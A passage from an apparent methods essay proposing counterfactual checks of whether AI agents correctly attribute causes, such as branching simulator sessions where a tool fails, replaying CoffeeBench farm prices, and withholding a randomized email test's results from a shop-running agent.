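None of the studies in the table makes this comparison, but some of their simulators could support it. Ye's saved sessions continue from the same point with and without a change. Researchers could add two branches in which a tool fails at the same turn. The tool would fail in one branch because the agent had called it too often, and in the other regardless of how often the agent called it. Calling the tool less often would prevent further failures only in the first branch. In CoffeeBench, researchers could record the farms' prices as they respond to an agent's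 offers, then replay those prices to a copy of the agent whose offers have no effect.

Nobody can replay a month in a real shop, such as the one Claude ran in Project Vend, an early Anthropic experiment. But the desk shop's owner can do a similar check by running the randomized test of the third email described earlier and withholding the results from the agent. The owner can show the agent only the records of the offices that got the third email, ask how much that email lowered the reply rate to the next message, and compare the answer with the test's estimate.
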